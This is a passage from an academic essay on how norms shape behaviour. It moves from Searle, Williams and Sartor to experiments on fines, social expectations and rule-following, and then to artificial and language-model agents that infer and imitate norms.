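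Searle holds the opposing view that people create reasons independent of their desires whenever they make a promise. In *Rationality in Action* (2001), he imagines a customer who orders a beer, drinks it, and then tells the waiter that he has examined his motives and found no reason to pay. Searle finds this absurd because, by ordering the beer, the customer intentionally gave himself a reason to pay that would bind him later, whatever he then wanted. Searle agrees that people usually pay willingly, but he thinks they want to pay because they recognise that they owe the money.

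In 1964, Searle tried to derive an "ought" from plain facts. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars". By saying this, Jones makes a promise and so places himself under an obligation, which means that, other things being equal, he ought to pay. R. M. Hare objected that the derivation works only for someone who already accepts the rule that promises bind. An anthropologist who takes Hart's external point of view could report that these people count Jones as obligated, without agreeing that he ought to pay anything. Hare's objection is a good one against deriving an "ought" for everybody, but it has less force against Jones, who used the rule when he wanted Smith to trust him.

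Williams could say that the drinker almost certainly has some motive to pay, such as a sense of fairness or a dislike of scenes. If he has none, other people can call him dishonest and refuse to serve him again. Williams doubted that telling such a person he still has a reason to pay adds anything to these criticisms. Searle thought it adds the main point, that the drinker has made a mistake in reasoning as well as behaving badly.

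Neither view supports defining an obligation by the goals of the person who has it. Searle's drinker owes the money whatever his goals are. Williams was writing about reasons, and his argument leaves room for an obligation that some people have no reason to fulfil. But the two views imply different ways for an obligation to affect behaviour. Conte's group, like Williams, requires every new goal to connect with something the agent already wants. An agent based on Searle's view could adopt the goal of paying directly because it had promised to, as a BOID agent can.

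A designer could imitate Searle's agent by giving a robot moved only by its own goals a standing goal of keeping promises. The two would behave identically unless the robot lost that goal. Williams would then say that the robot no longer had a reason to keep its promises, while Searle would say that it still had the reason but had become unable to respond to it. No test of the robot's behaviour could decide between these descriptions.

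The difficulty is that "reason" can mean either what explains an action or what justifies it. The robot's beliefs and goals may fully explain why it waited at a red light with an ambulance stuck behind it, without showing that it should have. The fine-avoider's waiting may be justified because pedestrians are crossing, even though their safety played no part in its decision. Williams connects the two by requiring that a reason be able to explain an action, whereas Searle holds that a reason can exist even if the person never responds to it.

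This dispute matters only if reducing norms to goals is supposed to justify compliance as well as explain it. The fact that the city wants robots to wait does not justify waiting without a further reason why robots, or their owners, should do what the city wants. Delegation provides part of that reason for people who asked the city to keep order on their behalf, but a person who never did so can still ask why the city's goals should matter to her.

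### A fine for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000) reports an experiment that is often taken to show that people lose a motive for complying when violations carry a price. The experiment ran in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. The contract did not specify any consequence for the parents.

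For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded the number of late pickups. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels per child, then just under $3, for a delay of ten minutes or more. The fine was small beside the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels or the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking, and a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres added it to the monthly bill, and the money went to the owner, not to the teacher who had stayed late. At the start of the seventeenth week, they withdrew the fine without explanation. The other four centres never introduced one. These are the average numbers of late pickups per centre per week:

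| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups rose for a few weeks in all six centres, then levelled off at about twice the original rate. They did not fall when the fine ended.

According to the usual explanation, which *Is a Fine Still a Price?* calls "intuitively powerful", the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. Before the fine, they had seen that time as a favour they should not abuse, but afterwards they could pay 10 shekels and feel no guilt. Gneezy and Rustichini propose this explanation but see a weakness in it. When the fine ended, the teacher's time was free again, so the old restraint should have returned. To explain why it didn't, they have to add another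 norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

They also give an explanation in which everybody is rational and selfish. At first, parents do not know whether the owner is severe and might expel a child, or mild and would at most charge a small fee, so they limit their lateness to be safe. They learn from the fine that the owner is mild, so they come late more often, and they still believe this after she withdraws the fine. This explains all three periods without any norm of restraint. A third possibility is that the fine moved the parents from one stable pattern to another. Once several parents are late on the same day, one more is almost no extra trouble for the owner, so each has less reason to hurry.

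Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that they cannot decide between the selfish explanation and the norm-based one from their data. Another of their experiments gives some support to the norm-based explanation. They paid people 60 shekels to take a test of 50 questions and offered some of them an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer. This group did worse than people who were offered only the 60 shekels. Offering a tiny payment seems to have changed how people saw the task, although it was a reward for effort and not a fine.

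The day-care study is therefore weaker evidence about norms than its reputation suggests. The researchers counted pickups and did not measure what the parents thought, so the parents may never have been following a norm of punctuality. The study also does not show that fines generally fail. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have worked. They mention that many American centres charge much more, in proportion to the delay, and seem to have few late parents.

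Parents came late more often after the centre introduced a fine, which shows that a sanction can do something other than make a violation more costly. If their beliefs had stayed the same, neither selfish nor respectful parents, as Boella and van der Torre define them, would have come late more often. Respectful parents would have kept trying to be punctual. Selfish parents who already expected no penalty would have kept coming late whenever it suited them, and the fine could only have made them more careful. So the fine must have changed what the parents believed about the centre. If they were selfish, they learned how little the centre would do to them. If they were respectful, they stopped believing that the centre wanted them to be punctual and concluded that paying would satisfy it. If that conclusion was correct, the centre no longer had the goal that makes punctuality an obligation,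 and a parent who paid and came late violated nothing. A planner that treats every penalty as a fixed cost cannot represent either change in belief.

### A legal system that nobody holds in mind

The parents at least knew the one rule that concerned them. Sartor (2012), in *Intentional compliance with normative systems*, points out that a modern legal system successfully guides what people think and do even though it is too large for anyone to hold in mind. He presents this as a challenge to theories like Conte and Castelfranchi's, in which a norm influences behaviour through an agent's belief about that norm.

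The challenge is greatest for those who think that norms exist only in individual minds. Di Lucia and Passerini Glazel describe one such theory, which the jurist Leon Petrażycki published in 1909–1910. Petrażycki held that a norm is an impulse a person experiences towards or against some action and mistakenly projects onto the world. He compared this with calling a roast "appetising", as if the appetite were in the meat. On this theory, a tax rule does not exist while nobody is thinking about it, even though a court could apply it tomorrow. Southwood and Eriksson's account would also exclude most of the tax code, because it requires that a norm be widely accepted and that everyone know it is.

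Sartor's answer is that people treat large systems differently from isolated social norms. They have to remember the isolated norms one by one. Towards a legal system, they adopt a general intention to comply with the whole of it. In *Commitment to comply*, a talk from the same year, he writes this as a conditional intention, here in simplified notation:

INT_x(A | O_N A)

Agent x intends to do any action A if a particular normative system, N, makes A obligatory in the circumstances. Suppose a woman opening a bakery intends to obey the law but has never heard of the rules on labelling allergens. When an adviser tells her that she must display a list of allergens, she comes to intend to do so. She does not have to be persuaded that the rule is good, and she can forget it if she closes the bakery.

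People may adopt the general intention for many reasons, including self-interest, concern for others, reciprocity or a sense of duty. If a legal system reliably reflects moral reasons, its requirements are evidence of what is worth doing, even for someone who can't see why. The obedience Castelfranchi calls alienated would then be more reasonable, but only under such a system.

A policy of complying out of self-interest is less stable. Always complying may be better for an agent than never complying, but complying only when it benefits him looks better still. Sartor describes an opportunist who has the general intention to comply but makes an exception whenever complying would leave him worse off. This exception defeats nearly all of the intention's purpose, because he now complies only when he loses nothing by it. To make a difference, a policy has to hold in at least some cases where breaking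 the rule would benefit the agent.

Sartor's answer preserves a modified version of the causal claim. The agent no longer needs a separate normative belief for every norm that governs it, only a belief about which system it is dealing with and some way of finding out what that system requires. The answer does not help define obligation by the agent's attitudes, because the intention leaves what N requires for the agent to discover, and Sartor works out those requirements from the norms and the facts without mentioning what the agent believes or wants.

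The formula also applies whether or not N deserves compliance. Sartor's examples include a judge who swears to uphold the constitution and Adolf Eichmann, who swore obedience to Hitler. The same intention can explain the conduct of both without justifying either. Another example is a shop-owner who decides to follow all the rules of a mafia gang threatening her. She forms a general intention to pay every month and keep silent, although in Hart's terms she is only obliged to do so and has no obligation to.

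## What experiments with people and artificial agents show

Sartor's shop-owner pays the gang because of her beliefs about it and her own goals. According to the causal claim, people comply with genuine norms in much the same way, because they believe that a norm is in force and this belief gives them a goal. To test this, experimenters have to change people's beliefs about a norm without changing what they would gain by breaking it. The day-care study could not separate these effects, because the fine changed both the price of lateness and the parents' beliefs.

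### What others do and what others approve of

Bicchieri's definition of a social norm includes empirical expectations, about what others will do, and normative expectations, about what others think one ought to do. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, describe an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez that measured normative expectations. One player proposed how to divide $10 with another, who could reject the proposal and leave both with nothing. The proposer could split the money equally, keep $8, or let a coin decide between these options. Proposers were more likely to choose the coin if they thought many responders would consider it fair. On average they guessed that 79 per cent would, although only 52 per cent did, so some of them may have acted on a mistaken belief about what others approved of. But the correlation doesn't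 show that the belief caused the choice, because proposers who wanted the coin's even chance of $8 may have persuaded themselves that others approved.

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, manipulated participants' expectations. In their experiment, one player divided $10 with another, who could not refuse the division. Before choosing, some dividers read that 60 per cent of the dividers in an earlier session had shared the money roughly equally, and others read that 60 per cent had kept $8 or $9. Other messages reported what 60 per cent had said dividers *should* do. All the messages were true, because the researchers selected sessions with those results. The payoffs were the same whichever message a divider read.

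The messages changed both what dividers expected, which the researchers checked by paying them for accurate guesses, and what dividers did. Bicchieri and colleagues report that when a divider expected 50 per cent of others to choose fairly instead of 45 per cent, the probability that she did so herself rose by about 6 per cent. *Do the Right Thing* reports that when the two kinds of expectation conflicted, beliefs about what others would do predicted a divider's choice. Beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for beliefs about what others would do.

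This result fits Bicchieri's definition, but it doesn't show what goal the dividers had. A divider who read that most people kept at least $8 may have concluded that no norm applied, or may have accepted the norm but not wanted to be the only person giving up money to follow it.

Empirical expectations sometimes matter only about as much as normative ones. *In science we (should) trust*, a study in nine countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, asked people to rate how likely a fictional character was to stay at home, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 7.57 when the character had high expectations of both kinds and 4.93 when both were low. When only one kind was high, the average was 6.06 or 5.77, depending on which. These are predictions about a fictional character, and people may be wrong about what influences their own behavior.

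Normative expectations may matter more when nobody is watching. In an experiment reported in *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms*, people who could break a norm unobserved complied if they saw others' normative expectations as legitimate. Conte's group call a norm a "legitimate prescription" without explaining legitimacy, but legitimacy does at least seem to affect behaviour.

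Averages also hide large differences between people. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* sorted participants in a long-running game by how their contributions to a group depended on their expectations. In the second of two waves, 9 per cent gave more only if they expected others to give more, 12 per cent only if they expected others to think people should, and 14 per cent responded to both. The other 65 per cent gave about 50 points whatever they expected. Bicchieri's definition requires "enough" people to have a preference that depends on both kinds of expectation, and in this game only the 14 per cent clearly did.

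A person's own view of what is right also seems to matter. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, the two kinds of expectation together accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in contributions. Adding people's own beliefs about what one should contribute raised this to 31 per cent. This is only an association, but we would expect it if some people sincerely accept a norm, as Southwood and Eriksson require, and do not merely respond to what others think.

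### A red light that protects nobody

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) removed nearly every ordinary reason for compliance. They ran several experiments with 14,034 participants in all. In most of them, a participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. She started with 20 units of money, together worth $1, and lost one unit every second. The light turned green after twelve seconds. The researchers told her that the rule was to wait for green, but also that she would earn most by moving as fast as possible. Crossing early harmed nobody and carried no penalty.

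Seventy per cent of participants waited at the traffic light. When participants first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost them, 58 per cent still waited. In a version that replaced the traffic light with a grey area and a cross, 60 per cent waited, so habits from real roads probably explain little of the result.

Other participants decided whether they would wait in each of five scenarios. For some, the scenarios differed in how many people followed the rule, and for others in how many disapproved of breaking it:

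| What varied between scenarios | Share who waited if it was 0–20% of people | Share who waited if it was 81–100% |
|---|---|---|
| People who follow the rule | 29% | 56% |
| People who disapprove of breaking it | 35% | 56% |

The two kinds of expectation had similar effects here, perhaps because each participant considered only one of them. Bicchieri and Xiao's dividers, by contrast, had to choose between the two when they conflicted.

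About a fifth of the participants waited in every scenario. They resemble the norm-respecting robot, whose reason to wait depends on the rule and not on other robots or fines. Gächter and colleagues treat such people as evidence of an intrinsic respect for rules. Some of them may only have wanted to please the experimenter, but Gächter and colleagues reply that every rule requires something of people, so the study is about their willingness to do as the experimenter asks. This reply is reasonable for laws and orders but less convincing for customs that nobody issues, such as wearing black to a funeral.

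In a further set of experiments, the researchers added other reasons to wait:

| Reasons to wait | Share who waited |
|---|---|
| The rule alone | 55% |
| The rule, and a $1 donation to charity that crossing early would cancel | 61% |
| Both of these, and a 10% chance of losing all earnings for crossing early | 62% |
| Both of these, and a 90% chance of losing all earnings for crossing early | 78% |

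A 10 per cent risk of a penalty made almost no difference. People who weigh gains and losses would be expected to ignore it, because waiting cost them about half of what they could earn. Unlike the day-care fine, it did not reduce compliance. A 90 per cent risk made waiting the more profitable choice and clearly increased it. Even so, 55 per cent of people waited without the donation or the penalties, and the two together raised that share by only 23 percentage points.

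The stakes were small, and the rule tested patience as well as obedience. Nearly all the participants were American online workers. The experiments measured beliefs and behaviour but not the goals that are supposed to connect them. Someone who waits in every scenario may have a goal of respecting rules or may follow simple instructions without forming one, and the circle on the screen moves the same way in both cases.

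### Agents that recognise norms and agents that imitate

Programmers can remove artificial agents' ability to form normative beliefs and see what changes, which experimenters cannot do with people. Campennì, Andrighetto and colleagues (2009), in *Normal = Normative?*, used EMIL agents to challenge the common view that norms spread by imitation. Their agents could move among several social settings until a barrier suddenly stopped them. Agents with a module for recognising norms then formed new normative beliefs, and so created new norms, whether or not the actions concerned were the most frequent. An agent that only copies the majority could not have started a norm this way.

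In the later simulations by Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte, agents that could internalise a norm sustained cooperation for longer after punishment ended. This result follows quite closely from the design, because agents that have internalised a norm no longer calculate the risk of punishment.

A simulation like this shows that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern, given the designers' other assumptions. It doesn't show that people use that mechanism, because others may produce the same pattern. Cooperation would also outlast punishment among agents that were slow to discover that punishment had ended, or among agents like Bicchieri's that kept cooperating because they expected their neighbours to. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to observe people in a situation where the explanations predict different behaviour.

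The traffic-light task partly tests the assumption, in the model of internalisation, that seeing an unpunished violation lowers a norm's salience by twice as much as seeing a neighbour comply raises it. Gächter and colleagues showed participants the recorded movements of up to six people who had done the task earlier. Among participants who saw no one else, 77 per cent waited in this round. Watching others wait made no significant difference, but a single violator in a group of two or more lowered the figure by about eight points, and six violators lowered it to 55 per cent. An agent that copied the majority would have ignored one violator among six. In a separate experiment with 490 people, watching violations made breaking the rule seem less inappropriate, but following it seemed as appropriate as before.

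People are therefore lopsided in the same direction as the simulated agents. This is evidence against simple majority imitation, but it doesn't single out the EMIL design, because an agent that only revised its empirical expectations more sharply after bad news than after good news would behave the same way.

### Inferring a norm from what nobody does

An EMIL agent considers a norm only after somebody has said "must" or called an action wrong. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) infer norms from behaviour alone. A learner assumes that others pursue their own interests within a shared set of norms, and it looks for actions that self-interest does not explain. If an agent that likes apples walks around a tree on somebody else's land, the learner can infer that there may be a rule against taking the apples.

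The learner updates its confidence in each possible norm *n* by Bayes' rule whenever it sees an action *a*:

P(n | a) ∝ P(a | n) × P(n)

Suppose the learner starts 5 per cent confident that the rule exists. It thinks that an agent would walk around the tree nine times in ten if there were a rule and three times in ten if there weren't, so each detour triples the odds in favour of the rule. After six detours, the learner is 97 per cent confident. In the main experiment, it complies with any norm it is confident enough in.

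Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated world of apple trees beside a river that gradually became polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including one requiring cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30 per cent dirty. A learning agent watched them for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. By the end, it was at least 95 per cent confident in an average of 83 per cent of the norms they followed. Earlier methods that learned from sanctions by trial and error had needed millions of steps.

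But only 32 per cent of the norms the learner believed in were among the five. Some of the others overlapped logically with real norms, and some arose by accident. For example, because the cleaners did their work, nobody ever had to move about when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, and the learner concluded that doing so was forbidden. It also missed evidence for a real norm. Farmers had a duty to pay the cleaners but often had to run after them to do it, so the learner saw many failures and was only 40 per cent confident that the duty existed.

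The learner makes both mistakes because, in the formal model, believing in a norm means believing that all agents comply with a certain rule nearly all the time. This belief contains no "ought", so it avoids the circularity in Conte and Castelfranchi's account, but it also reduces norms to regularities. The learner then has difficulty distinguishing a ban from a situation that never arises, or a duty that people fail to fulfil from no duty at all.

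The model explains agents' belief in norms better than their goal of following them. Its agents never punish one another, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave each of them an internal penalty for breaking the norms it believed in. With this motive, three learners that started without norms came to agree on some, many of which served no purpose. Norms could also outlive the agents that followed them. When newcomers replaced agents that died, a ban on eating too many apples survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps. The obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because newcomers seldom saw anyone fulfil them.

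Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggested that language models could supply a Bayesian learner's initial guesses about which norms exist. More recent studies have tested whether language models can recognise, infer and follow norms without such a learner.

### Language models that answer questions about norms

Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, asked five models about familiar norms, such as knocking before entering a room and not littering. They gave the models thirty short stories and a comic-strip version of each. In each story, a character obeyed or broke a norm, and bystanders sometimes responded with praise, advice or a scolding. The models answered eight questions about every story and comic strip, including what the norm was, whom it applied to and whether anyone had violated it.

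The models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly for text and 84 per cent for pictures. The best, GPT-4o, scored 99 and 93 per cent. The models did worst on metanorms, which are norms about enforcing norms, with a median accuracy of 75 per cent across text and pictures. In those stories, a bystander scolded the violator and then scolded others for letting the violation pass.

Two of the researchers chose the correct answers, though outside readers who checked two of the five norms agreed with at least 95 per cent of their answers. GPT-4o wrote the stories and drew the pictures, and was also one of the models tested. To check for bias, the researchers had another program draw the littering stories, and GPT-4o still did best. It was no longer a leading model by 2026, so current models may do better. More fundamentally, models can learn from their training data that people should not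 litter, so answering questions about littering doesn't show that a model could discover an unfamiliar norm or that it would follow one.

### A newcomer that copies too much

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested both of these abilities with norms that no model could know from training. A newcomer, run by a small language model, joins two established agents to work on hard multiple-choice questions. The established agents follow an arbitrary norm, such as writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer also follows it, the established agents share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly. If not, they reply only "No response." and never explain why. Over 50 questions with three rounds each, the newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often later.

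A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten discussions rarely learned the norm, even when a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, ran it. Wynn and colleagues then added a module that rewrites the newcomer's messages before it sends them. They tried four kinds:

| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct edit | makes the message resemble those of the established agents |
| Infer and edit | puts the norm into words, then edits the message to comply |
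| Contrastive | compares accepted messages with refused ones before stating the norm |
| Theory of mind | estimates what each established agent believes the norm to be, then revises its own hypothesis |

Direct editing was the most reliable method, with the newcomer following the norm about 61 per cent of the time, even though it never states a rule. The method that first put the norm into words worked 63 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B. Newcomers followed norms about adding a symbol or phrase 61 per cent of the time, but norms about using a word an exact number of times only 17 per cent of the time.

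In a second experiment, individual established agents also had their own habits, which nobody enforced. One might put a star in every message, for example, while the norm required a lightning bolt. The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more of these habits it also copied. Modules that attended to refusals copied somewhat fewer habits, but still copied some. In one case the theory-of-mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt, but also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every message.

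Copying everything can be reasonable, since adding a star takes no effort and leaving it out might lead to exclusion. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a downside by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the established agents long-winded habits, such as starting with a sonnet. Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that preschool children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. The newcomers instead became worse at both answering the questions and following the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, both scores fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the newcomers kept copying and ran out of room. The best model they used was not among the leading ones of 2026, so stronger models might be more selective.

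Stating a norm, inferring what others believe about it and acting on it therefore do not always occur together in these systems. Direct editing produces compliance without a stated rule. A module can identify the right norm and still enforce three that do not exist, and estimating other agents' beliefs reduces this error but does not eliminate it. More accurate descriptions of the norm were not generally associated with less copying.

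People show a milder gap between judging and acting. When Gächter and colleagues asked people to judge the traffic-light task, about 90 per cent thought that others would consider crossing early inappropriate, yet only 58 per cent of those who knew what waiting would cost them waited. The people who crossed early earned more by doing so, whereas the newcomer had every reason to leave out the sonnet.

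### Whether a language model has beliefs and goals for a norm to enter

The causal claim assumes an agent whose beliefs and goals last long enough for a norm to change them. Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, argue that language models do not by themselves guarantee lasting commitments or coherent behaviour over time. They propose keeping an agent's norms, commitments and memories in separate stores and inserting the relevant ones into the model's instructions whenever it makes a decision. They do not test this design.

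Wynn and colleagues' newcomers already have a simple version of this arrangement. In three of the four modules, the normative belief is a sentence stored outside the model, which the module revises as evidence arrives and uses to edit the next message. The sentence functions partly as a belief because it lasts from one question to the next and affects what the newcomer sends. The goal also comes from outside the model, through instructions to take part in reasoned debate and to find ways of restarting the discussion if others won't engage.

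The model's contribution is less stable. With direct editing, Qwen3 8B began 62 per cent of its messages with the invented word "gramblix" when the norm required it, but only 2 per cent with "zorbax" when the norm required that. An agent that believed "messages here must begin with this word" and had the goal of complying should have managed both about equally well. This result comes from one small model with a module that never states the rule, and it leaves open whether larger models form more general beliefs.

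For an agent of this kind, it matters whether the causal claim is about the language model or the whole system. A designer can replace the stored sentence with a different norm and see whether the newcomer's messages change. If they do, the norm affects behaviour through something that functions as a belief, even if the model has no lasting belief of its own. This test would also show where the process fails. If the newcomer has the correct sentence and still writes the sonnet, the sonnet must have come from somewhere else.
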